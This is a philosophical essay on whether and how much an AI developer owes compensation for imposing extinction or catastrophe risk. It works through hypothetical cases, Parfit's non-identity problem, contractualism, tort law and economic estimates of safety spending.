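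Mira therefore needs a further argument for why the money should go to her rather than to the state. She could say that the developer made its extra profit by denying people like her protection they had a right to, so the profit came at their expense even though the developer took nothing from them. This argument is reasonable if Kumar is right that the developer owed the duty to them, but it is still weaker than Lee's, because Lee owned part of the cave.

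If the catastrophe happens and scars Mira's lungs, she has a better argument for a larger sum. The principle the developer broke exists to protect people from such injuries, so it would be natural for the developer to pay for the injury and not just the disregard. But it would owe her the full $400,000 only on a non-comparative account of harm such as Shiffrin's. Kumar's theory could then explain why the developer is accountable to Mira, and Shiffrin's would determine how much it owes her.

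## Who has a claim if an AI extinction risk never materialises?

Suppose the dangerous transition ends in 2040, nobody dies, and both Mira and the girl in Azerbaijan grow up with healthy lungs. They lived through a pure risk, meaning exposure to a possible harm that does not occur. Kumar would say that the developer still wronged them, just as the speeding driver wronged the parent and child she missed. But paying them more than a token sum would be easier to justify if the danger itself had made them worse off.

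### Is living with a risk already a loss?

Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that exposing someone to a risk harms them even if the risk never materialises. If someone flies passengers in a plane after neglecting to repair its engine, the passengers belong during the flight to a group of travellers who die more often than others, and they would prefer to belong to the safer group. On her view, people are worse off when the world is not as they prefer it to be, so the flight is bad for the passengers even if they land safely.

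One difficulty is that most of us want to be safe only because we don't want to be hurt. A woman may want her train to run on time only because she wants to reach a wedding. If it is late but she still arrives before the ceremony, she has lost nothing she cared about for its own sake. The passengers who land safely seem to be in the same position. Babies raise a further problem. Mira, as a baby in 2032, has no preferences about risk, yet it would be strange if the danger were bad for her parents but not for her.

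The legal philosopher Stephen Perry objects that risk is only a product of our ignorance. According to an essay in *Lex Loci 2013*, a student law journal, he reasons that if the world is deterministic and we knew every fact about it, we could tell in advance which exposures would end in injury. Some people would suffer an injury and everyone else would suffer nothing, so risk would not be a separate loss. Finkelstein replies that this matters only if injuries are the only losses that deserve compensation. That is fair, but it gives us no reason to think that other losses deserve it.

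Her account also fits AI less well than aviation. Airlines can count crashes over millions of flights, but nobody has a record of worlds that built superintelligence, so there is no group whose death rate Mira shares. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues more generally that regulators have no good moral reason to focus on such frequencies. He adds that if liability requires harm, imposing a risk defined by frequency should be neither a tort nor a crime.

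John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy instead. He compares imposing a risk with laying traps on land where someone walks. Even if she never steps on one, she can no longer walk there safely, so she has fewer acceptable options. But his account depends on the mere possibility of injury, so a trap that works once in 200 times seems to take away as many options as one that works half the time. The girl in Azerbaijan would also face the same danger from AI whether she became a doctor or a baker, in her village or in Baku. The danger lowers what she can expect from every life open to her, but the only option it removes is a life free of the danger, which nobody could choose.

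Some risks cause harms that almost everyone would recognise, such as fear or money spent on precautions. But compensating people for these harms would produce a strange pattern of payments, because a journalist in London who lies awake worrying about superintelligence would have a claim, while a girl who has never heard of it would not.

In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends a version of Finkelstein's approach but acknowledges that it goes against the dominant view. It is hard to point to anything the two girls lack in 2041 because of a danger that has passed. But in 2035 their prospects were worse than they should have been. Whether that justifies a payment depends on whether we judge the risk ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by the harm that results.

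### Why courts refuse damages for risk alone

Courts mostly judge ex post. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, report that judges and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, so a claimant cannot sue for negligence merely because someone exposed her to danger. They want to change this, and their suggested remedies include damages based on the risk itself. (This is Ronen Perry, not Stephen.)

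The leading American case on payment for a risk of future harm is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had put misleading alerts in the files of 8,185 people, suggesting that they might be on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. According to JD Supra's *Landmark Ruling in TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a jury awarded all 8,185 a total of $60 million, later reduced to $40 million. The 6,332 whose reports had not been sent argued that they had been at risk of the same thing. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this risk did not entitle them to sue for damages in a federal court.

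The majority compared an alert that nobody outside the company read with an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. It also gave an example similar to Kumar's reckless driver, in which a woman who drives just ahead of one and gets home safely would normally celebrate rather than sue. The claimants might have had a stronger case if they had shown that the risk caused them a separate injury, such as distress, but many did not know about the alerts, and the girl in Azerbaijan would have the same problem.

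As *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision* explains, a risk of future harm may still be enough for an injunction, a court order to stop doing something. An injunction would be more useful to the two girls than money, but only while the danger lasts. In 2035 they might ask a court to order the developer to switch off its faulty 2028 system, but by 2041 there would be nothing left to stop. The decision limits only who can sue in federal courts, so it doesn't settle what a legislature could require a developer to pay, or what the developer morally owes.

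### The farmer under the flight path

Contractualists also disagree about timing. Ex ante contractualists would discount a person's objection to a risk in proportion to how unlikely the injury is. Ex post contractualists would give the objection full weight if somebody will almost certainly be injured, even though we can't yet say who.

Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the ex ante view gives the wrong answer about compensation. In the paper's example, Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a busy flight path and never flies. He is one of ten million people in this position, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by falling debris. Debris hits Jeb and he loses his left arm. It would take $500,000 to make up for the injury.

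The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person injured by debris, or they could pay all ten million people 50 cents each in advance and nothing afterwards. About ten people will be injured, so either scheme should cost about $5 million. Before the accident, each scheme is worth 50 cents to Jeb, so if he cares only about expected value, he has no reason to reject the advance payment. An ex ante contractualist must then say that a man who has lost his arm can claim nothing more because he has already had his 50 cents, which Endörfer calls callous.

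Giving Jeb both payments doesn't solve the problem. A scheme that paid everyone $1 in advance and nothing afterwards would be worth just as much to him beforehand, and would still leave him with an uncompensated injury. Kumar says we also have a duty to help injured people when doing so requires little sacrifice. Endörfer replies that if this help is worth much less than $500,000, the ex ante view remains callous. But if it is worth as much, ex post contractualists can rely on the same help to justify air travel, and their view no longer looks so restrictive. Its apparent restrictiveness was the main reason for preferring the ex ante view.

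Endörfer's answer about risk aversion is less convincing. Most people would rather be insured than have 50 cents, but he says a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds. Paying that much to ten million people would cost $100 billion, or 20,000 times as much as compensating the injured. He replies that the total doesn't matter to a contractualist if enough travellers share it. But a traveller could reasonably ask why she should pay far more for a scheme that gives less to the people who are hurt.

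### Why extinction reverses the problem

The airlines can compensate Jeb after debris falls on him because he is still alive and they still have money. After an extinction, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

Endörfer uses Robert Nozick's definition, on which a payment fully compensates someone if it leaves them no worse off than they would otherwise have been. In 2041 the girl in Azerbaijan is alive and unharmed, so by this standard she needs no payment to be fully compensated. If everyone had died in 2040, no payment could have compensated her. Judged ex post, the right amount is either zero or impossible to pay, and only an ex ante judgement gives a figure in between. Nozick also influenced the view that compensation can make an otherwise objectionable risk permissible. But he recognised a "free-floating fear" that remains even when people know they will be fully compensated,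 and promising a payment that only survivors can collect would do little to calm it.

Compensation for extinction can therefore only be a payment for the risk itself. Paying only for the risk is callous in Jeb's case because it denies $500,000 to an injured farmer, but extinction would leave no injured person to refuse. The objection would apply again if a catastrophe left survivors. If Mira had scarred lungs, the developer could not dismiss her claim by pointing out that it had already paid for the risk.

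Extinction also creates a problem for the ex post view. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable if the chance that at least one person will suffer it is close to one, and says ex post contractualism will usually prohibit an activity if the foreseeable harm is death. Debris that killed about ten farmers would meet the foreseeability test. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people would not, even though the expected number of deaths is 80 million, because the deaths would happen all together or not at all, leaving a 99% chance that nobody dies. Endörfer also offers a simpler test for evenly spread risks, under which a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people faces about a one in *n* chance of it. A 1% risk to everyone far exceeds that, so the two tests give opposite results for extinction.

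### How large a share would offset the risk?

Bostrom and colleagues say that the girl in Azerbaijan should receive a "commensurate" portion of the benefits, but do not say how much that is. One answer is the amount that would make the whole gamble, judged in advance, neither good nor bad for her.

Let *p* be the probability of extinction and *L* the loss to her if it happens, expressed in money. She receives a share *s* only if humanity survives, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. Her expected gain is (1 − *p*)*s* and her expected loss is *pL*. These are equal when

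(1 − *p*)*s* = *pL*, so *s* = *pL* / (1 − *p*).

The share is the loss, *L*, multiplied by the probability of extinction, *p*. If *L* is $1 million and *p* is 1%, the developer would need to pay the claimant only $10,000 in advance. If it pays her after the risk has passed, she should receive $10,000 divided by 0.99, or about $10,100, because she might not have lived to collect. If *p* is 20%, the advance payment is $200,000 and the later payment is $200,000 divided by 0.8, or $250,000.

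The table multiplies these shares by eight billion people and compares the total with 2017 world output, which Bostrom and colleagues put at $81 trillion. Output has since grown, so the multiples would now be somewhat smaller.

| Probability of extinction | Share for each person | Total for eight billion people | Compared with world output in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $1 | $8 billion | 0.01% |
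| 1% | $10,100 | $81 trillion | 1 times |
| 5% | $52,600 | $421 trillion | 5 times |
| 10% | $111,100 | $889 trillion | 11 times |
| 20% | $250,000 | $2,000 trillion | 25 times |

In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those levels, no company or government could pay everyone out of today's economy. But payment is due only if the AI transition goes well, when there may be much more wealth to share. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that annual output would have to reach about $6,000 trillion for 5% of it to provide everyone with $40,000 a year. An economy that size could pay everyone's share for a 1% risk with just over 1% of one year's output, and for a 20% risk with a third.

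If the developer surrendered an extra profit of $400 billion, each person would receive $40, which by this formula would offset a risk of one in 25,000. Surrendering an extra profit of $40 trillion would give each person $4,000, enough to offset a risk of 0.4%. Mira's risk is 2%, so neither payment would be nearly enough.

### The limits of putting a price on death

Every share in the table depends on *L*. The rate of $1,000 per percentage point applied to Mira's risk values her life at $100,000. American agencies use about $10 million when they decide which safety rules are worthwhile, and that figure would make every share ten times larger. But the agencies' figure is meant for deciding how much to spend on reducing small risks, not as a price at which anyone would sell her life, and it becomes less reliable as the risk grows. Someone who would accept $10,000 for an extra 0.1% chance of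 dying might refuse any sum for a 50% chance.

This is because extra money matters less the more a person has. Suppose the best life that money could buy would be 1.25 times as good for the girl as her life without AI. If the risk is 20%, even unlimited wealth leaves her with an expected value of 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which equals the value of her life without AI. At 21%, no payment could compensate her for the risk. The formula doesn't account for this because it values every dollar equally.

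Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for everyone, with a realistic level of risk aversion, would pay a great deal to reduce the danger of extinction and might choose not to build transformative AI at all if some danger remained. Gambling on enormous wealth could be worthwhile only if more consumption could make people better off without limit.

Another problem is whose valuation to use. If *L* depended on what each person would pay for safety, a Californian would receive far more than a villager in Azerbaijan because the Californian is richer. Using the same *L* for everyone avoids this, but then *L* reflects a decision about equality rather than a measurement. The payments can offset the danger only if they come from wealth that people would not otherwise have received. If governments raised $81 trillion by taxing the people at risk, those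 people would on average be compensating themselves.

A developer that paid enough compensation would still not necessarily be entitled to take the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks a passenger and her family whether he should jump over an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. By the formula, an extra $10,100 each would make this a fair gamble, but the family could still say no, and the driver would have to wait. Endörfer similarly thinks it would be wrong to fire a revolver with five loaded chambers at someone's legs, however generously the gunman paid for any injury.

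AI companies have not asked people whether they accept the risk of extinction. Häggström wants voters to decide in elections where AI is a central issue. He doesn't think each person should have a veto, since that would prevent almost any large project. A payment that nobody agreed to in advance may make the gamble less unfair, but it doesn't mean that people consented to the risk.

He also warns against judging each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. If companies accepted that risk for every new model, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. A share for a single release would be about $20,400. Someone who lived through all 35 and received one payment at the end should get just over $1 million.

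### Paying people or protecting them

The money would usually be better spent on making AI safer, because a cheque for $10,100 does not change the 1% risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much it would be worth spending on AI safety.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the $10 million value of a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than the country's annual output of about $85,000 per person. What matters next is whether spending actually reduces the risk. He multiplies three quantities:

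- how far the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, cautiously put at 0.01%
- the size of the risk, put at 1%
- the value of an average American's remaining life, which is about 180 times a year's consumption

The product, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, is 0.018, so even these cautious figures justify spending about 1.8% of output. In his fuller model, Jones assumes that half of the 1% risk is avoidable, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that avoidable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of output a year for a decade. When he varies the assumptions, the best level averages more than 8%, and at least 1% is justified in most cases. Spending nothing is best only where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. For comparison, Americans lost nearly 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

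Jones gives no weight to future generations in these results, so the case for spending rests only on people already alive. His estimates are sensitive to how well spending works, which nobody has measured. But they don't require anyone to decide who is owed what, and they avoid the problem of paying people who may be dead.

Compensation could still encourage developers to spend more on safety. With *L* at $1 million, the expected bill for a 1% risk to eight billion people is $80 trillion. Reducing the risk to 0.9% would lower the bill by $8 trillion, roughly what the world would spend in ten years at 1% of its 2017 output per year. A developer that had to pay the full bill would therefore have a strong reason to make that reduction. But no developer can pay more than it owns. If it would go bankrupt at either level of risk, the larger bill would give it no additional reason to reduce the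 risk.

### Which people were ever in danger?

The formula is simplest to apply to someone who was alive throughout the danger. If the girl in Azerbaijan had a 2% risk of dying, her share would be about $20,400. For everyone else, *p* depends on when they were conceived.

| Person | Conceived | Risk of dying in the extinction | Offsetting share if *L* is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl in Azerbaijan | Before 2027 | 2% | $20,400 |
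| Mira | 2031 | 2%, of which 1.2 points come from later decisions | $12,200, or $20,400 if the choice of the fast route also counts |
| Mira's cousin | 2039 | 0.2% | $2,000 |
| Mira's brother | 2045 | None | Nothing |
| Someone never conceived | Never | None | Nobody to pay |

Mira faced the same risk as the girl in Azerbaijan, but her claim for the 0.8 points that came from the fast route depends on one of the answers to the non-identity problem. Her cousin was conceived after most of the danger had passed, so he can claim only for the risk that remained. Nearly all of that risk probably depended on decisions that did not affect whether he existed.

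Mira's brother, who would be conceived in 2045, was never in danger of being killed by an extinction in 2040. There is a 98% chance that the transition goes well and couples go on having children, and he may be one of those children. There is a 2% chance that everyone dies in 2040, including his parents, and he is never conceived. By the time he exists, it is certain that the extinction did not happen, so his *p* is zero and so is his share.

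This is different from Parfit's broken glass, which lies in the wood until a child steps on it. Mira's brother would be in that child's position if the danger continued. If the transition left behind a system that might still kill everyone in 2060, he would be at risk from conception and would have a claim for that risk, just as Mira does.

Someone might reply that the developer put him at risk of something just as bad, because extinction in 2040 would have meant that he never existed.

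As with Mira's chances of existing on each route, the size of this supposed loss depends on when we measure it. If his chance of ever existing was one in a trillion in 2027, a 2% risk of extinction reduced it by 0.02 trillionths. If *L* is $1 million, that reduction is worth two millionths of a cent. The loss looks larger if we start from the fact that he exists, but then we also know that the extinction did not happen. The reply seems persuasive because it combines his certain existence in 2045 with the uncertainty in 2027 about whether extinction would happen.

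This argument also works against him. If never existing would have been a loss to him, then existing is a gain, and he almost certainly owes that gain to the developer's choice of the fast route. So he can't complain that the developer nearly deprived him of life without also crediting it with making his life possible.

The reply would also imply some strange debts. Suppose his parents quarrelled in 2044 and nearly separated. The quarrel threatened his existence far more than a 2% risk of extinction did, but we wouldn't say that they owe him compensation for it. He can be glad that they stayed together, just as he can be glad that humanity survived.

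Mira receives $12,200 and her brother nothing, although they live in the same house and are equally healthy, because she spent nine years in a danger that he never faced. This may seem unfair, but if she had lived through a war that ended before he was conceived, few people would think that he should receive a share of her payment. He could inherit the money if she died before the developer paid and left it to him, but the debt would still be for her risk. He might also have a claim to some of the wealth from AI for reasons unrelated to danger.

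Because nobody conceived after 2040 has a claim of this kind, the number of claimants would fall over time. In 2060 nobody under about nineteen would have one. By 2150 all the claimants would probably be dead. However, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might free people from ageing, in which case the girl in Azerbaijan could still be alive and owed compensation.

People who never exist have no claim to an offsetting share, just as they have no right to a minimum. For people who count future lives, considering only those with claims leaves out almost everything at stake. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10 quadrillion people could still live on Earth, which makes the eight billion people at risk less than a millionth of the total.

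Whether the absence of future generations would be bad is a separate dispute. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes two views. On the "equivalence view", which Torres holds, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On this view, if everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity's end would not be bad. On the "further-loss view", extinction is also bad because of what would then never happen, such as trillions of happy lives or the completion of science. Parfit, who held a view of this kind, thought the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%.

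Neither view gives a claim to the people who might have lived. On an equivalence view, there is no further loss to compensate. On a further-loss view, the loss may be enormous, but none of those people has suffered it. It may instead be a loss to humanity as a group, or a reason to protect the future without owing that protection to anyone in particular.

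## Can a duty owed to no one in particular support compensation?

Parfit thought that we can have a strong reason to protect future people even if none of them could complain that we failed to. In 1984, he stated part of this reason as the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q. According to Q, if two outcomes have equally large populations, the one with the lower quality of life is worse, even if different people would exist in each. Suppose that equally many children would be born after 2027 on the fast and slow routes. The children of the fast route live with an extra 0.8 points of risk, which under Q is a reason against that route, even though Mira is no worse off than she would have been.

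Parfit also asked whether the objection to a choice is weaker if the choice is worse for nobody. He imagined a health service that can afford only one of two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a condition that gives the child they are carrying a handicap, and treat those who have it. The other would test women who hope to conceive for a condition that would give their child the same handicap. This condition always disappears within two months, so the programme would advise women who have it to wait before conceiving. Either programme would lead to 1,000 healthy children a year instead of 1,000 children with the handicap.

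If the health service cancels the pregnancy tests, 1,000 children a year will have a handicap that treatment would have spared them. Cancelling the preconception tests instead would leave just as many children with the handicap, but those children would not have existed if their mothers had waited to conceive. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile, because the children in one group would be no worse off than those in the other. This is his No-Difference View. Its main rival is the Two-Tier View, on which we have some reason to avoid bad effects that are worse for no one in particular, but a weaker reason than if they were worse for particular people.

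Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, argues that the Two-Tier View goes round in a circle. Imagine three outcomes, in each of which one person lives to 60 and another to 80:

- A: Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80.
- B: Harry lives to 60 and Tom to 80.
- C: Dick lives to 60 and Harry to 80.

If we give extra weight to people who exist in both of the outcomes being compared, B is better than A because Tom is better off in B, C is better than B because Harry is better off in C, and A is better than C because Dick is better off in A. Parfit thinks it is more sensible to call all three outcomes equally good.

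The No-Difference View does not imply that Mira has the same claim to payment as the girl in Azerbaijan. Parfit says that if doctors could cure both groups of children, the children would have an equal claim to the cure, but that claim depends on the handicap and not on who caused it. Mira and the girl in Azerbaijan may have equal claims to treatment for their lungs, but so does a boy whose lungs were scarred in a forest fire that nobody started.

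Parfit placed the main objection to Depletion under beneficence. In one version of the case, later people are much better off than we are, though not as well off as people would have been under conservation. If the same people would live either way, we would be denying them large benefits for the sake of small ones to ourselves. Parfit doesn't think this would be unjust, since they would still be better off than us, so the objection must be that we failed to do enough good. When he then looks for a principle that also works when different people would exist, he is trying to improve our account of beneficence, not of what we owe to people we have wronged.

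### From Q to the repugnant conclusion

Q applies only when the same number of people would exist in both outcomes, and the two routes would probably lead to different numbers. The simplest way to extend Q is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. The total view agrees with Q when the numbers are equal, but it also implies the repugnant conclusion.

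In one of Parfit's examples, a life stops being worth living when its level of well-being falls to zero. A million people at level 1,000 have a total well-being of one billion, while a hundred billion people at level 1 have a total of a hundred billion. On the total view, the larger population's world is therefore better, although each life in it is barely worth living. Parfit compares this with a heap of milk bottles that each hold one drop but together hold a lot of milk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reply that the conclusion isn't really repugnant, or that almost every credible theory implies some version of it, but most still find it repugnant, as Parfit did.

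The total view is also a poor basis for compensation. The $400,000 that would cover Mira's treatment and lost earnings could instead help two couples who can't afford children have one each. If those two happy lives add more to total wellbeing than Mira's injury takes away, the births are better on the total view, even though creating two other people doesn't settle a debt to Mira.

### Parfit's later answer

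By 2017, Parfit thought it had been "a bad mistake" to rely on impersonal principles. Many people reject them because they think this part of morality should be about what is good or bad for people. He argued instead that causing someone to exist with a life worth living gives that person an "existential benefit". Her life is good for her, even though never existing would not have been worse for her. On this view, one outcome can be worse than another because it benefits the people in it less than the other outcome would have benefited different people.

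This led Parfit to the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, on which an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and in another way if it benefits each person more. The world of a hundred billion people gives a hundred times more total benefit, but the smaller world gives each person a thousand times more. Parfit thought the difference per person mattered more, so he judged the smaller world better. He submitted the essay the day before he died and regarded it as unfinished.

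Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, shows that the repugnant conclusion returns if the larger world has ten trillion people. It then gives 10,000 times more benefit in total, while the smaller world still gives each person only 1,000 times more. If a tenfold lead was enough to decide Parfit's example, it should be enough here too. Masny tries several repairs:

- If the benefit to each person always came first, one person at level 80 would be better than a million at level 79.
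- If the total had to lead by a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the larger world would simply need more people.
- If no total could outweigh a very large drop in each person's well-being, small drops could still add up to a large one. A million people at level 10 would be better than a thousand at level 100, and a billion at level 1 would be better than the million, but the thousand would be better than the billion.

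Masny still thinks Parfit's new principle makes the conclusion easier to accept. On the total view, the larger world is better once it has more than a billion people, whereas on Parfit's principle, with the tenfold rule, it needs ten trillion people. Parfit's principle also gives weight to how good each life is.

The principle is about benefits to people, but it does not give Mira a complaint. It compares the benefit she received from the fast route with the greater benefit another child would have received from the slow one. That child never existed, so nobody can owe her anything. Parfit thinks that people in Mira's position have reason to be grateful for the smaller benefit.

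Parfit makes a similar point with two mothers. Any child Sarah has will die at 40 from a disease that causes no earlier trouble. Clare's child will die at 40 from the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months, she can have a different child who will live to 80. Most people think that Sarah may have her child and that Clare should wait. Yet if neither waits, their children have equally good lives, so Parfit concludes that Clare's act must be wrong because of what she could have done for the child she would have had by waiting, not because of what she does to the child she has. If so, it would be odd for Clare's child to receive compensation when Sarah's child does not.

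Kumar could reply that the two mothers treat their children differently, because Sarah has a good reason for what she does and Clare doesn't. But that reply depends on what each mother can justify to her child, while the Wide Dual Principle compares only how good the outcomes are.

The principle gives its strongest reasons in cases where compensation is impossible. Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children. The end of humanity would then be worse for nobody, but he thinks it would probably be very much worse than survival because later people could have had such good lives.

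### Four differences between compensation and beneficence

| Question | Compensation | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand payment? | The person who suffered the loss, risk or wrong, or someone acting for her | Nobody in particular, though anyone can criticise a refusal |
| What fixes the amount? | What the payer did to her | How much good the money would do, and what it would cost the giver |
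| Who must pay? | Whoever imposed the loss, risk or wrong | Anyone who can help at a reasonable cost |
| Does the duty lapse if others need the money more? | Not for that reason alone | Yes, because the money should go to them |

An impersonal principle can imply that taking the fast route in 2027 is wrong without implying that the developer must pay anyone in 2041. By then the choice is in the past, and the principle requires only what would make things go best from that point on. Under it, the developer should give because it is rich and can help, and an equally rich supermarket chain that never built an AI system would have the same duty.

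Cost also matters more to a duty of beneficence than to a duty to compensate someone for harm. Boonin compares choosing to have a worse-off child with failing to give a small sum that would save a distant child's life, and many people think that failing to give is not wrong. Parfit answers that it is wrong to make things much worse if some alternative would be worse for nobody, violate no rights and have no other moral flaw. But this doesn't settle how much we must give up when the better choice is expensive. A developer could say that paying everyone would cost more than morality can demand of a donor, whereas a careless driver can't refuse on that ground to pay for someone else's broken leg.

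The last row of the table matters most for a fund meant for future people. Suppose the developer has $1 billion to spare in 2030. It knows that faults in its systems will cost each of a million people about $2,700 in 2080, and that none of these people would have existed on the slow route. If it invests the money at 2% a year after inflation, it will have about $2.7 billion by 2080, just enough to compensate them. They will have incomes of $50,000 a year. The developer could instead give the $1 billion in 2030 to a million people who live on $1,000 a year, which would double their incomes for a year.

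The later payment would raise each recipient's income for a year by about 5%. If equal percentage rises do equal good, as economists often assume, doubling an income does about 13 times as much good as a 5% rise. On the total view, the money should therefore go to the poor in 2030. Economists discount benefits to richer generations for the same reason.

If the developer owes each of the million people $2,700, it still owes them that money even if they are well off. Someone who dents a rich man's car owes him the cost of the repair, even if the money would do more good in a famine appeal. In a severe famine, the developer should perhaps use the $1 billion to keep people alive, but it would still owe $2.7 billion in 2080 and have to find the money elsewhere. If its only duty were beneficence, it would have nothing left to pay after spending the $1 billion on famine relief.

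Parfit's views about outcomes are compatible with paying such a debt. He thinks we ought to save our own children even when we could save more children who are strangers, although that outcome would be better. So he accepts that we are sometimes required to act in a way that doesn't produce the best outcome. Paying a debt could be another such requirement, but something other than the value of the outcome would have to explain why the developer owes it.

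The developer would also face the same choice every year. If its trustees had to do the most good they could, they would have to give up the fund as soon as they found enough people poorer than those of 2080, which would probably happen before then. Parfit warns of a related danger. He finds it plausible that we ought to give some smaller benefits to people alive now instead of larger ones to future people, but he warns that if every generation did this, they might together "wreck the Earth".

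Beneficence can also require more than compensation does. If AI left the people of 2080 with only $1,000 a year, an extra $2,700 would do each of them more good than $1,000 would do a poor person in 2030, so the developer should save the money for them. If they needed more than $2,700, the developer's duty would not be limited to the damage it had caused. Beneficence also covers Mira's brother, who has no claim to compensation because he was conceived after the danger had passed.

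### A levy that needs no victim

A government could make developers pay for the danger they create without asking whom they have harmed. This would follow the polluter-pays principle, under which polluters bear the costs of their pollution. Some countries already make nuclear operators pay to deal with their waste.

Suppose the levy is $1,000 per percentage point of risk for each person the government expects to be exposed. To estimate how many children will be alive in 2040, an official doesn't need to know who they will be or whether the same children would exist on the slow route. For a child with Mira's 2% risk, the original developer would pay the full $1,100, including $800 for the fast route. The No-Difference View supports charging for the fast route because it treats danger to a child as equally bad whether or not that child would otherwise have existed. Under the levy, a developer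 also wouldn't pay less for having disrupted more lives.

The levy therefore determines who must pay and how much, but the claim belongs to the state. Mira can't demand the money or stop a minister from settling for half of it. The levy would discourage dangerous choices just as strongly if the government spent the proceeds on roads. Even if the government reserved the money for people injured by AI, their share would depend on the scheme's rules rather than on anything the developer owed them.

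### Treating future people as if they had claims

Another option is to ignore the non-identity problem when making policy. Hoffmann (2020), in *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology*, points to the end of Parfit's 1983 paper, where Parfit asks whether we should pretend that choices such as the Risky Policy are against the interests of people in the further future. Parfit says they are not, but he would be "tempted to suppress the argument" because he doesn't want people to care less about the remote effects of their policies.

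A legislature could entitle anyone injured by an AI system to claim damages from its developer, and forbid the developer to argue that the claimant would not otherwise have existed. The injured person would then hold a legal claim, which they could enforce or waive, and the amount would depend on their injury. The law would still rest on the impersonal justification that policies that take future people seriously tend to have better results.

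That justification makes Mira's claim less secure. If legislators found in 2060 that the money would do more good for someone else, their reason for passing the law would become a reason to repeal it. Repeal might wrong her if she had planned her life around the payment, but the wrong would be the legislature's broken promise in 2060, not the developer's choice of the fast route in 2027. Someone conceived after the repeal would not have this complaint.

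She would also lose the acknowledgement that usually comes with compensation. A court could order the developer to pay as if it had wronged her, but the order would not show that it had. A levy avoids this difficulty because it can be imposed without any claim about what the developer did to a particular person.

### Carey's duty to living children

Carey (2022), in *Circumventing the Non-identity Problem*, argues that duties to people who are already alive require much of what duties to future people would require. He uses "moral overdetermination" for cases in which someone has several independent reasons to do the same thing, each sufficient on its own. For example, Albert shouldn't steal from Betty because her property is hers, and also because he promised Charlie he wouldn't. Someone who couldn't explain what is wrong with theft could still see that Albert should keep his promise.

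Carey's argument depends on our interest in being able to choose to raise a child who has a good chance of a fully flourishing life, one in which she succeeds in the projects most valuable for her. He calls this ability Capacity X. He thinks even people who don't want children benefit from having the choice, and that anyone who takes it away harms them.

Suppose today's adults adopt a policy that makes each generation richer until one distant generation, Y, can have only children whose lives are worth living but who have little chance of flourishing fully. The members of Y then lack Capacity X, so they can't flourish fully themselves. Their parents therefore couldn't raise fully flourishing children either, and so lacked Capacity X too. Carey repeats this step until he reaches the children who are alive today. These children exist whatever policy the adults choose, so the policy leaves them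 worse off in the ordinary sense.

In Mira's story, the claim would belong to people such as the girl in Azerbaijan, who was already alive in 2027. If the fast route makes the world too dangerous for children to have good prospects, it takes away her chance to raise a child with good prospects, whichever child she would have had.

The argument is convincing over one or two generations, since many parents would consider it a serious loss to be unable to give their children a good start. It is harder to believe that the girl's own life goes worse because her descendants will struggle in 600 years, when neither she nor her grandchildren will ever find out. Because Carey requires a *fully* flourishing life, even a tiny loss counts, but it can support only a weak duty.

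Carey accepts that these are almost certainly not our strongest reasons to protect future people, and that other considerations can outweigh them. He also thinks our duties to distant generations weaken as our ability to affect them declines. He allows that present people may sometimes put their own need for food, healthcare or education first, but finds it much harder to justify harming later people for luxuries. A badly needed medicine might therefore justify the fast route, but earlier profits for the developer would not.

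Mira would benefit if the developer respected this duty, but she would have no claim if it didn't. If Albert breaks a promise to Charlie by stealing from Betty, the promise explains why Charlie can complain, but not why Albert should repay Betty. Similarly, any payment for the loss of Capacity X would go to the girl in Azerbaijan. Carey thinks that success in other projects can't simply make up for losing the chance to raise a flourishing child, so money might be a poor remedy even for her. The developer could fulfil its duty to her only by keeping the world safe enough for her to have that chance.

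## Can a community that spans generations hold the claim?

On Carey's argument, the people with a complaint are those who were already alive in 2027. Other writers give the claim to something that existed in 2027 and will still exist when all those people are dead, such as Mira's country. A nation, a people and humanity as a whole are transgenerational communities, meaning groups that persist while new members replace old ones. The argument runs as follows:

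1. A transgenerational community remains the same community while its members die and others are born.
2. The developer's choice in 2027 changes who is born into the community, but the community exists on both routes.
3. One route can therefore leave the community worse off than it would otherwise have been.
4. If the developer had a duty to the community not to do this, the community has a claim to compensation.
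5. The claim lasts as long as the community does, so people born later inherit it as members.

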